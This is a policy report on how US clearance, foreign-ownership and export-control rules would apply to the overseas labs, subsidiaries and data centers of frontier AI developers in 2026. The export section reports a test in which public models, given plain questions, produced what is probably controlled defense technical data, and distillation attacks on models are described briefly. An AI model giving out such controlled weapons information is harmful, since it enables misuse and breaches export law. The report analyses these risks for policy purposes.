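# Overseas operations of US frontier AI developers under a defense-style security regime

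## What do AI developers run abroad, and what would a defense-style regime be?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have sales offices and research teams in other countries, sign contracts through foreign subsidiaries, and run their models in foreign data centers.

The US government has binding security rules on who may own a defense contractor, enter its buildings, work on its projects and receive its information. A defense-style security regime for AI would apply rules modeled on these to frontier developers. No such regime was in force as of December 2026. The government had offered developers testing and help with security on a voluntary basis, and in one case had used export law to restrict a developer's models. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight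 Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

### Four kinds of operation abroad

Most of the foreign offices of US AI developers handle sales and policy. OpenAI chose London for its first foreign office in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had opened or announced others in Dublin, Paris, Brussels, Munich, Zurich, Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic opened or announced offices in cities including London, Dublin, Zurich, Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru, Paris and Munich. Most people in such offices sell to businesses, support customers or deal with regulators. They need to use the finished model, as a customer does, but have little reason to access its weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has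 them run the model.

Research teams abroad are fewer and matter more for security. Google DeepMind is the extreme case. DeepMind began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, Google's mainly American AI lab, in 2023. Alphabet, an American company, owns the combined organization, but its headquarters is in London, where researchers work with colleagues in California on Gemini, Google's frontier model family. It also has research groups in Zurich and Paris.

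OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and smaller research groups in London and Zurich. A foreign research site of this sort consists mostly of a few people and their login rights, and it can be fragile. OpenAI announced its Zurich office in December 2024 with three researchers hired from Google DeepMind, and all three had left for Meta by the following summer.

A foreign subsidiary may consist of little more than contracts and a payroll, but its legal form still matters. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an Irish company that contracts with European customers. US export law treats a company organized abroad as a foreign person, a term that also covers anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. This holds even if an American parent owns every share, so a transfer from San Francisco to a wholly owned subsidiary in Dublin can be an export,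 just like a transfer to an unrelated company.

The data centers that US AI developers use abroad differ in who controls the building. Google owns large ones in Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland, Denmark, Singapore, Taiwan, Japan and Chile. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, and their cloud suppliers, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, offer the models from sites in Europe and Asia to serve customers there from nearby machines. Other data centers are partner-hosted, meaning that a foreign company or government owns or runs the site and a US developer uses it. In 2025 OpenAI announced projects of this type in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom. Such sites can take some time to start operating after they are announced, and even then they may not hold the newest model weights.

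### Why location matters for something that can be copied

Model weights are easier to steal than a fighter jet, which is large and one of a small number, because weights are a file that can be copied. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but for illustration, a model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out of the building in about 27 minutes. The owner would still have the original and may not notice the theft, and no one could recall the copy.

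Location matters little for some threats, because an engineer in London can log in to a cluster in Texas and a customer in Tokyo can send prompts to a server in Oregon. If the engineer's account has permission to download the weights, it makes little difference which side of the Atlantic the disks are on. Security against these threats depends on access controls, so a badly run site in California is worse than a well-run one in Zurich.

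Other threats do depend on location. A government has physical power over the machines on its territory, and its courts can order a local company to hand things over. An intelligence service can more easily approach staff, cleaners and electricians in a country where it already operates. American investigators can search a building in Virginia with a US warrant but need local cooperation to search one in Abu Dhabi. Staff abroad also know training methods, and rules about where files are stored can't protect that knowledge.

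In a distillation attack, someone queries a model remotely in bulk and trains an imitation on the answers, which copies part of the model's capability without moving its weights. A regime that only guarded physical sites would therefore leave a good deal uncovered, which is why export rules on model access are also relevant.

### The parts of a defense-style regime

The rules for contractors who hold classified information are in 32 CFR Part 117, usually called the NISPOM rule. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company or site may have access to classified information. A personnel clearance is a separate decision about an individual. Investigators look into the person's history, finances and foreign contacts, and an agency then decides what level of classified material the person may see. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify for a personnel clearance.

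Before clearing a company, the government reviews it for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). If a foreign interest could steer the company, the company must reduce that influence before it can be cleared, for instance by giving American directors control of decisions about classified work. The review concerns a company's investors and parents, so a London lab with an American parent raises a different problem from an American lab with a Gulf investor. Frontier developers have both foreign labs and foreign investors. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic.

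Export licensing is a separate system with two main sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for defense items and services. Both can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shows it to a foreign person in the United States.

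Finally, protected facilities are rooms and computer systems that the government has approved for sensitive work. They have guards, logs, restricted networks and limits on what people may carry in and out.

The parts of the regime would affect some of developers' foreign operations more than others. The table is inferred from defense practice, because nobody has yet applied such a regime to AI.

| Part of the regime | Foreign operation under most pressure | Reason |
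|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Subsidiaries and the research sites they run | A foreign legal entity is an awkward candidate for a US clearance |
| Personnel clearance | Research teams | Many of the researchers are not US citizens |
| Limits on foreign ownership | Partner-hosted data centers | The host may also be an investor |
| Export licensing | All four kinds | Weights, technical knowledge and possibly model access cross a border |
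| Protected facilities | Research sites and data centers | These are the places where weights or training methods could sit |

A defense-style regime would affect sales offices least. A salesperson in Munich who uses the same product as the customer needs no clearance under any version of it. Export rules could still apply to that office if the US government restricted use of the AI model itself.

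The NISPOM rule protects classified information, and a company normally comes under it because a classified contract requires it. A commercial AI model is private property that no agency has classified, so a defense-style regime would need another way to cover it. Congress could attach similar duties to model weights by statute, or agencies could write them into contracts. Export law already covers privately developed, unclassified technology. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and forced their removal from public access.

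### What is in force

President Trump signed the main civilian instrument, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process had to include a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model".

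A participating developer can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The order has no provision on foreign offices, foreign staff or data centers abroad.

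Most of what the agencies then built is not public. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework, and the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, a coalition asked the president to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The list of companies in the testing program is not public either. The NSA's deputy director did not name them, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

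Fortune, citing Axios, reported that submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review window, and that the developer's own employees face limits on using them. Those limits would matter a lot to foreign sites. At Google DeepMind, for example, researchers in London could lose access to a model they helped build. Whether the framework treats staff differently by nationality or location is not public.

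The White House followed with a companion document for the security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on June 5. The memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, but section 4(c) is closer to a defense-style regime than anything else now in force. In that section, Trump gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation attacks. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting personnel, better data center security, and technical support similar to what defense firms receive.

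The wording seems to include American models held abroad but leave out the data centers that hold them. The technology to be secured is "America's most cutting-edge AI", which plausibly covers an American model wherever a copy is stored. The help with data centers is for "our Nation's data centers", which most naturally means those on American soil. Help with vetting is also limited in practice, because US agencies know far less about a Swiss researcher's past than about an American's. The only passage on allies, in section 4(e), concerns sharing intelligence about foreign AI that threatens the United States, and it sets no terms for American companies' sites in allied countries.

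NSPM-11's 120-day deadlines fell on October 3, 2026. Besides the partnerships, two documents were due that could become requirements: a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices, and standard methods for testing AI systems, including high-security ones. The agencies do not appear to have published either document or announced any partnerships under section 4(c). This is weak evidence of inaction, because the memorandum requires both documents to go through White House review first. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the National Security Advisor among the strategy's reviewers. Parts of the testing methods may also be classified, and agencies can start a partnership without announcing it.

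The baseline practices are for the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as government agencies. Developers would encounter them through procurement. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's policies will become contract requirements. Under section 3(b) of the memorandum, agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against those policies. Developers that don't want government business can decline all the voluntary measures, but those that do may find some of them hard to refuse.

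Two autumn initiatives drew attention but imposed no binding duties. In one, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its layers concerns foreign ownership or the location of staff and weights.

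Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence would lead it. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA, the civilian cyber agency that had a leading role in the June order, was missing from the project. If a binding regime comes, the intelligence agencies look better placed than CISA to shape it.

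As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the frontier AI bills before it. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from June, has a title on frontier AI with sections on transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and federal control over state AI laws. Judging by their headings, these sections set disclosure and audit rules, which a developer could probably satisfy while keeping its researchers in London. Any bill's reach abroad will depend on whom or what it regulates. A duty on the developer and its affiliates would cover a subsidiary in Zurich even if the bill did not mention Switzerland. A duty on facilities in the United States would not cover foreign sites, and would give companies a reason to put sensitive work there.

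## Could a foreign office or subsidiary be cleared for classified work?

The United States does not give facility clearances to foreign companies, so a developer's subsidiary in Dublin or Zurich can't get one. A London office of the American company itself almost certainly can't either. Americans posted to such an office can hold personnel clearances and do some classified work there, but the classified material has to stay on premises that the US government controls.

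These answers come from the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule covers foreign owners of American companies at length, but covers American companies' foreign sites in a few paragraphs.

### Which companies qualify

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance and can't apply on its own. The sponsor must be an agency with classified work to give out or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The company must also need classified information to meet a US or foreign government requirement. For most contractors, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether to grant the clearance.

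Under section 117.9(c), a company can be cleared only if it exists under the laws of the United States, a state, a territory or a recognized tribe, and is located in the United States or its territories. It also needs a record of lawful business dealings and enough cleared staff to run its security, and it must not be under foreign influence so strong that a clearance would go against the national interest.

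The senior manager responsible for the facility, the security officer, and the official who runs the insider threat program must hold personnel clearances. They must be US citizens unless circumstances are exceptional. Other people with power over the company or its classified contracts, such as majority shareholders and top executives, must either get clearances or be excluded from classified information by a board resolution.

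DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately, so an American parent's clearance doesn't cover a Swiss company it owns. The Swiss company is ineligible both because it exists under Swiss law and because it operates in Switzerland. The London branch of a Delaware corporation does exist under US law, since a branch is part of the same legal company. But according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a branch must need access and "meet all other requirements", which include being in the United States. Registering the London team as a new Delaware company wouldn't help, because the team would still be in London.

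The rule allows limited clearances for a single contract, even for some foreign-owned companies, but the company must still meet the conditions on US organization and location. Section 117.7(n) also lets a contractor request a waiver of any provision if it explains why compliance is impractical and offers another safeguard. An American developer could request one for a London branch, but it would have to propose a duration, which suggests that the clause is meant for temporary problems rather than for a permanent research lab.

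Foreign defense firms get clearances from their own governments. American contractors then get assurances of those clearances through DCSA, under the part of the rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *International security requirements*.

### Foreign researchers

Many people in a foreign lab are not US citizens, so they could not get a personnel clearance no matter where they worked. In rare cases the government can instead grant them a limited access authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one program or project, and ends when that work does.

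A person can get this authorization only if they have unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract and no cleared or clearable American is readily available. A leading machine learning researcher might well qualify, but the authorization doesn't cover intelligence information, material on secure communications, or anything US officials haven't approved for release to the person's own country. Employers also can't build up a reserve of cleared staff, because they may request access only for people who need it for current work.

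Section 117.19(f) also bars a contractor from assigning a non-US citizen abroad to a program that involves classified access. A Swiss researcher with a limited access authorization could therefore use it in California but not in Zurich.

### Americans posted abroad

A cleared American in the London office may have access to classified information for a specified classified contract with the US government, NATO or a foreign government. The main difficulty is storage. Contractor employees abroad may store classified information only in places the US government controls, which in practice means a US base, embassy or consulate, or another building that a US agency occupies. The eCFR text separately forbids storage at an American company's overseas divisions or subsidiaries.

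The employee can temporarily take material out of the embassy if the contract requires it or an export authorization allows it. An embassy official must first check the authorization and the need, and the employee must sign a receipt and return the material after working hours. Under eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, a contractor may send classified material to a US government site abroad, such as the embassy, only if a classified contract provides for it or the contracting agency agrees in writing.

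US classified information can lawfully reach a foreign subsidiary in one way, through a foreign government. For example, the US government can transfer the information to the British government under an export authorization, and the British government can pass it to the subsidiary for a British contract. British law then governs access, including access by an employee the American parent sends to help.

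These procedures suit documents that someone reads briefly and then locks away, but they would be very awkward for AI development. If model weights were classified, a cluster in London that held them would be storing classified information continuously, so it would have to be inside a US-controlled site. A few cleared Americans could perhaps work from terminals in an embassy, with the weights on servers in the United States, but a research department of several hundred people could not.

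### Foreign owners and the ladder of remedies

A company that meets the conditions on location and citizenship can still be denied clearance because of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under section 117.11, an American company has this problem when a foreign interest has the power, even if it has never used it, to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work.

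DCSA considers several factors together:

- any record of espionage against US targets;
- the company's record of obeying US law, including any penalties for transferring technology without permission;
- the sensitivity of the information the company would see;
- the size and source of the foreign stake, traced up to the ultimate parent;
- security agreements between the two governments;
- any ownership or control by a foreign government;
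- anything else that shows a foreign interest could influence the company.

The remedies for foreign ownership form a ladder, which Corporate Compliance Insights ranks in the order below, from least to most intrusive.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder can't elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Control does not change. The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that it is kept away from classified information |
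| Security control agreement | The shareholder has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | The shareholder keeps its seat, and at least one cleared American outsider joins the board |
| Special security agreement | The shareholder owns or controls the company | The shareholder keeps a direct voice in the business but can't have a majority on the board |
| Voting trust | The shareholder owns or controls the company | Cleared American trustees take legal title to the shares and run the company |
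| Proxy agreement | The shareholder owns or controls the company | The shareholder keeps title to the shares, and cleared Americans cast its votes |

Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, the foreign owner receives the profits and can keep a veto over a few matters, such as selling or dissolving the company. The company can compete for any classified contract, but one under a special security agreement may need a separate government finding that its access to the most sensitive categories of information, such as Top Secret, is consistent with US national security interests.

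Every remedy stricter than a board resolution requires a permanent security committee of the board. The outside directors, trustees and proxy holders who serve on it must be US citizens living in the United States who have had no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner. The whole process can take years, according to *National security, legal readiness, and U.S. engagement for international dual-use technology companies* (Nuzum, 2025).

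FOCI can also come from loans, contracts or reliance on foreign income. The remedies in these cases are more commercial. The company may have to change or end a contract, pay down a debt, find other customers, or separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of its business.

### A foreign owner above, a foreign lab below

A London lab owned by an American company has no votes in its parent and can't replace the parent's directors, so it does not by itself put the parent under FOCI. It does come up in the review, because the parent must state on the standard disclosure form whether it owns 10 percent or more of any foreign business, and report significant foreign income. DCSA could worry about a parent that depended on a foreign lab for work it couldn't do at home, but this would be an unusual use of the rule.

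The difference affects how much the two sides can share. A company with a foreign owner may need up to four extra plans, and DCSA does not treat its FOCI remedy as final until it has approved the ones it requires:

- A technology control plan limits what non-US employees and visitors can reach, for example through separate work areas, special badges and escorts.
- An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from those of its foreign owner and affiliates, down to firewalls, email servers and remote administration.
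- An affiliated operations plan covers services that the company and its affiliates provide to each other.
- A facilities location plan deals with offices close to an affiliate's. The company generally can't share an address with its foreign parent.

*Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, a 2016 guide from DCSA's predecessor, DSS, describes how a company gets shared services approved. The company surveys its administrative and operational functions to find the ones it shares, identifies the risk in each, and works out safeguards with the employees involved. It then submits the plan for approval and must follow it.

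An American developer with no significant foreign owner would not have to write most of these plans just because it has a lab in London. It could share email, payroll and an unclassified code repository with the lab, as long as classified work stayed on approved systems and among cleared people. It would normally need a technology control plan if London researchers worked at a cleared site in California or visited it for long periods.

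If Congress applied the full set of plans to model weights and training methods, the effect on AI developers would be much larger. An affiliated operations plan is manageable when the shared services are payroll and travel booking. But researchers at a frontier lab may share code, chips and a training run across two continents, so the plan would have to cover most of what the company does.

### What BAE Systems did

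BAE Systems plc, based in London, is Britain's largest defense company. Its large American business makes the Bradley fighting vehicle and electronic warfare equipment for the F-35. That business is a separate Delaware corporation, BAE Systems, Inc., which operates under a special security agreement with the US government and the British parent, according to BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers*.

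The agreement provides for outside directors, who form a Government Security Committee with other board members based in the United States. The committee oversees compliance with US security and export rules and meets regularly with US officials. The board has included Gina Haspel, a former CIA director, according to BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*. The company's chief security officer carries out the agreement and is also responsible for industrial, physical and cyber security (BAE Systems, 2024).

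Under this arrangement, the British parent owns the business and has a say in how it is run, but it can't have a majority on the American board or unauthorized access to classified work. BAE Systems says the agreement allows it to supply the Defense Department, intelligence agencies and Homeland Security.

This is good evidence that a company can do highly sensitive American work inside a foreign group, but much weaker evidence that a foreign lab could do the same inside an American group. The special security agreement restrains an owner, and an AI developer's London lab doesn't own its American parent. The agreement also made BAE's American company eligible for a US clearance, but not the group's factories in England. The same agreement for an AI developer would clear its California operations but not its London lab.

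The wall would also hamper an AI developer more than it does BAE. BAE's American engineers can design and build a vehicle with little help from their British colleagues, and many of the group's products clearly belong to one side of the wall. A frontier model is usually a single product that the whole research staff contributes to.

An American developer could still borrow part of the design by putting its classified work in a separate US subsidiary with its own board, networks and cleared staff. Its foreign labs would keep working on the commercial model, and the subsidiary would adapt finished versions of it. This would work only if the government wanted to protect what it did with the model, and not the commercial model itself.

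### Google DeepMind

On April 27, 2026, Google signed an agreement that lets the Defense Department use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon uses Google's models through an API, a software connection for sending them requests, and The Next Web reported that this access is on classified networks. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter urging the company to refuse.

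The Pentagon's deal to use Gemini doesn't require Google DeepMind's London headquarters to hold a US clearance. Researchers in London can help build Gemini as an ordinary commercial model, and cleared people in the United States can install it on a classified network. The Pentagon's questions and data are classified, but its use of Gemini doesn't make the original model classified.

London's role would shrink if engineers trained a version of Gemini on classified data. That version would probably be classified too, and the London lab couldn't store it. The lab's foreign researchers couldn't work on it from London, even with a limited access authorization. They might also be unable to see the results if it failed in use, which would be a problem if they were the ones who knew how to fix it.

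The same barrier could affect safety work. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If the reasons for an adjustment are classified, the uncleared researchers who designed the settings may not learn why the settings were changed or how the model behaved afterwards.

Demis Hassabis, the British co-founder of DeepMind, has led the combined lab from London. If DCSA decided that the head of the lab had influence over Google's classified contracts, Google would need either to get that person cleared or to pass an exclusion resolution. In the standard resolution, the board denies the person access to secrets and affirms that their position gives them no power to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. That is harder to affirm about the person in charge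 of building the model that the Pentagon uses than about a passive shareholder.

Google could reduce this problem by keeping classified contracts in a separate unit, and it has had a subsidiary for government customers, Google Public Sector, since 2022. It isn't public which Google companies hold clearances or how DCSA treats the London leadership. But the April deal suggests that Google DeepMind can work under the current rules while the government is only a customer for the finished model. If a regime covered the weights and training methods from the start, Google would have to end the London office's access to the frontier model, move the work, or persuade the US government to write an exception.

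### Foreign state investors

State investors raise the same FOCI question as any other foreign shareholder. Ownership by a foreign government, "directly or indirectly, in whole or in part", is also a separate factor, so even a small state holding counts.

The Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up MGX, which joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. That December, MGX invested in xAI along with the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman. In February 2026, GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic that also included MGX.

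The state funds' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are probably too small to give them much control. Anthropic's February round valued the company at $380 billion including the new money, so all the investors in that round together bought about 8 percent. As far as is publicly known, none of these funds has a seat on either company's board. If that is right, and if a fund's votes can't elect a director, a board resolution might be enough to address the foreign ownership. A board seat would probably require a security control agreement. The more intrusive remedies are for foreign owners that control the company.

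The commercial ties may matter more than the shares. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi data center that OpenAI plans to use, so people close to the Emirati government are both investors in OpenAI and suppliers to it. DCSA could treat those contracts as a separate source of influence and require OpenAI to change them or keep its classified work separate from them. It would also consider the UAE's security agreements with the United States and any record of espionage.

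### What if the research is never classified?

Most frontier research is unclassified, so the clearance rules don't currently apply to it, and the government could not simply decide to classify it. Under section 117.13(f), the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that it or someone working for it produced. Buying access to Gemini doesn't give the Pentagon ownership of the weights. As an exception, the Energy Department can classify nuclear weapons information even if a private company generated it, but Congress has passed no equivalent for AI.

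The Pentagon is trying to extend its rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to unclassified work. On May 7, 2026, it proposed a rule that would make many contractors disclose their owners and any foreign influence to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and reduce that influence where necessary, even if they never handle classified information. Many of them would face these requirements for the first time (Covington, *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). The rule could also apply to some commercial contracts if a senior Pentagon official found a risk to national security (Venable, *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note*, 2026).

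CODSIA (2026), a coalition of defense industry associations, said in its July comments that the proposal carries out laws Congress passed for fiscal years 2020 and 2021. So the Pentagon would not need a new AI law to apply the proposal to a developer that sells it models. But the proposal concerns ownership, so it could lead to questions about MGX's stake in OpenAI without affecting OpenAI's researchers in London.

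A rule covering the foreign labs themselves would probably need legislation or much stricter contract terms. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the main options in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study based partly on seven existing US security regimes. They expected mandatory standards, set by Congress, to give the most security and put the heaviest burden on industry. Standards for companies that sell to the federal government would be lighter, but a developer could avoid them by giving up federal business.

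The mandatory version in the RAND study would rely on checks such as audits, in-person inspections and government attempts to break into developers' systems. A lab in London could pass them all, though US inspectors would need British cooperation to carry them out. If Congress instead applied the eligibility conditions in section 117.9(c) to anyone holding frontier weights, the same lab would be ineligible because of its location, however good its security was.

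## When does sharing a model with a colleague abroad count as an export?

Unlike the clearance rules, export law already applies to much of what a developer shares with its foreign offices. Sending model weights to a London server is an export, and explaining an unpublished training method to a British colleague on a call can be one too. Most of these exports probably need no license today. Whether an export needs one depends on what the developer shares, where it goes and, often, the recipient's nationality.

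### Exports and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's EAR distinguish five kinds of transfer. The definitions below follow BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The examples are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | An engineer in California copies weights to a London server |
| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | The London office forwards the weights to Zurich |
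| In-country transfer | Changing the end user or end use within one foreign country | The London office gives the weights to a British partner company |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | A French researcher in San Francisco reads the training code |
| Deemed reexport | Releasing technology or source code abroad to a national of another country | A French researcher in London reads the training code |

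A release happens when a foreign person sees, hears or reads something that reveals the technology or code. BIS treats a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom would therefore count as an export to the United Kingdom.

An export needs a license only if another part of the rules requires one. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on BIS's list of controlled items are classed as EAR99, and companies can usually send them to friendly countries without a license. The EAR does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research.

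In November 2026 BIS removed its 2025 listing for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An unreleased commercial model is therefore probably EAR99 now, and its developer can normally send the weights to London without a license. BIS can require a single company to get a license by sending it an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

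A model that a London team trains itself is a harder case. American items stay subject to the EAR wherever they are, but foreign-made software that contains American software may not be. For most destinations, it falls outside the EAR if controlled American software makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, and American content counts as controlled only if it would need a license for that destination. If BIS began to require licenses for American training code, someone would have to estimate how much of a jointly built model's value came from the United States.

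### Everyday work in a lab

Copying weights to a London server is an export even if the developer owns the server and only Americans can log in to it. Unclassified files are exempt if they are protected by end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards and no one intentionally stores them in an arms-embargoed country such as China, so a developer could keep an encrypted backup in London without exporting anything. But the developer would normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and if the weights needed a license, knowingly giving London staff the key would need one too.

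A shared code repository can lead to several kinds of transfer at once. The developer exports the training code to the United Kingdom when a British engineer in London opens it, and makes a deemed export to China when a Chinese engineer in San Francisco opens the same file.

Deemed exports include source code and technology but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Showing model weights to a foreign employee in California is therefore a deemed export if the weights count as technology, but not if they are more like object code. Export rules may treat AI models as either software or technology, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The 2025 listing classed weights as technology, but its removal leaves their status less clear.

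A video call about training methods can release technology to every foreign person on it, even if nobody shares a file. Explaining a published technique is unlikely to count as a release. Unpublished details of how the company filters its data or recovers from a failed training run are more likely to count, so the developer may need to know who is on the call, where they are and their nationality.

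When a researcher abroad logs in to an American cluster, whether this counts as an export depends largely on what they can see. Someone in London who reads source code on a machine in Texas has received it abroad, even though the file never moved. If they only send prompts to the model and read the answers, whether that counts as an export is disputed.

The State Department's ITAR cover a narrower set of work but are stricter. They control technical data, which is information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defense item, and defense services, which are help that an American gives a foreign person with such an item. A company generally needs a license or an exemption to share the data or provide the service, even if the recipient is a close ally.

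Ordinary work on a commercial model involves neither. But the law firm Hinckley Allen (2023) advised that the results of AI research the Pentagon funds for military purposes come under the ITAR, and that Americans may not train foreign persons to use AI to develop weapons. Routine contact with London would become risky on such a project. Debugging sessions with controlled code and design discussions over Zoom can be exports, according to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, and a training dataset can be technical data if it reflects a weapon's performance.

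### When the model writes the controlled information

A model's answer can itself be controlled information. Both sets of export rules define controlled information by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

The article reports a test in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR expert, asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of defense item. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers used plain questions and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards. They didn't build anything to check the answers, so the test is better evidence that models can produce such information than that the information works.

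Much of what a model writes repeats public information, which the export rules mostly do not restrict. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something new, and a private answer to one user does not publish it, so the rules may still apply.

The developer is probably the exporter in these cases, because it decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The risk is higher with colleagues than with customers in one respect, because employees may use unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards than public ones.

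### Is a prompt from London an export?

For many years BIS's published position was that using software on an American server is not an export of that software. BIS (2009) first addressed cloud computing in an advisory opinion to a company that asked about renting out processing power. BIS reasoned that the service is not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, so the provider need not ask about nationality. However, unpublished manuals or technical advice could be controlled, and a provider would still need a license if it knew its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

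In a 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licenses for its foreign IT administrators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covered customers who use a finished application in the cloud without downloading it. It found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology". DeButts (2014) thought the three opinions together gave a complete account of how providers could lawfully serve users abroad.

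The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated remote access to a model as a controlled release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a break with BIS's consistent past approach and notes that the three opinions were still on the bureau's website. The law firm adds that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models were needed to develop, produce or use, a link that the legal definition of technology requires.

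The government's best argument starts from the exception BIS left open in 2014. A cloud word processor returns the customer's own document, but a frontier model may return technical information the customer never had, and on this view that answer is the export. The argument would support controls on particular answers, and perhaps on a model that often gives dangerous ones. It is a weaker justification for requiring a license for every foreign person and every prompt, since most answers contain nothing controlled.

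According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, a more practical difficulty is that officials were taking rules for separate transfers of an identifiable item and applying them to a service that people can use at any time. Indirect use is also a problem, because a London employee might never open the model but still use an internal tool or an AI agent that sends requests to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that such requests could also be deemed exports.

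The three opinions are more useful to a sales office than to a research lab because they offer little protection for sharing code, training logs or details of the model's design. A researcher in London usually sees all of these as well as the finished product.

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the department determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself require anyone to get a license. Its definition of remote access is not limited to people abroad, so a French employee in San Francisco who logs in to a cluster in Texas could be covered.

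The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republicans and two Democrats had already introduced a Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no action on the House bill after January 13.

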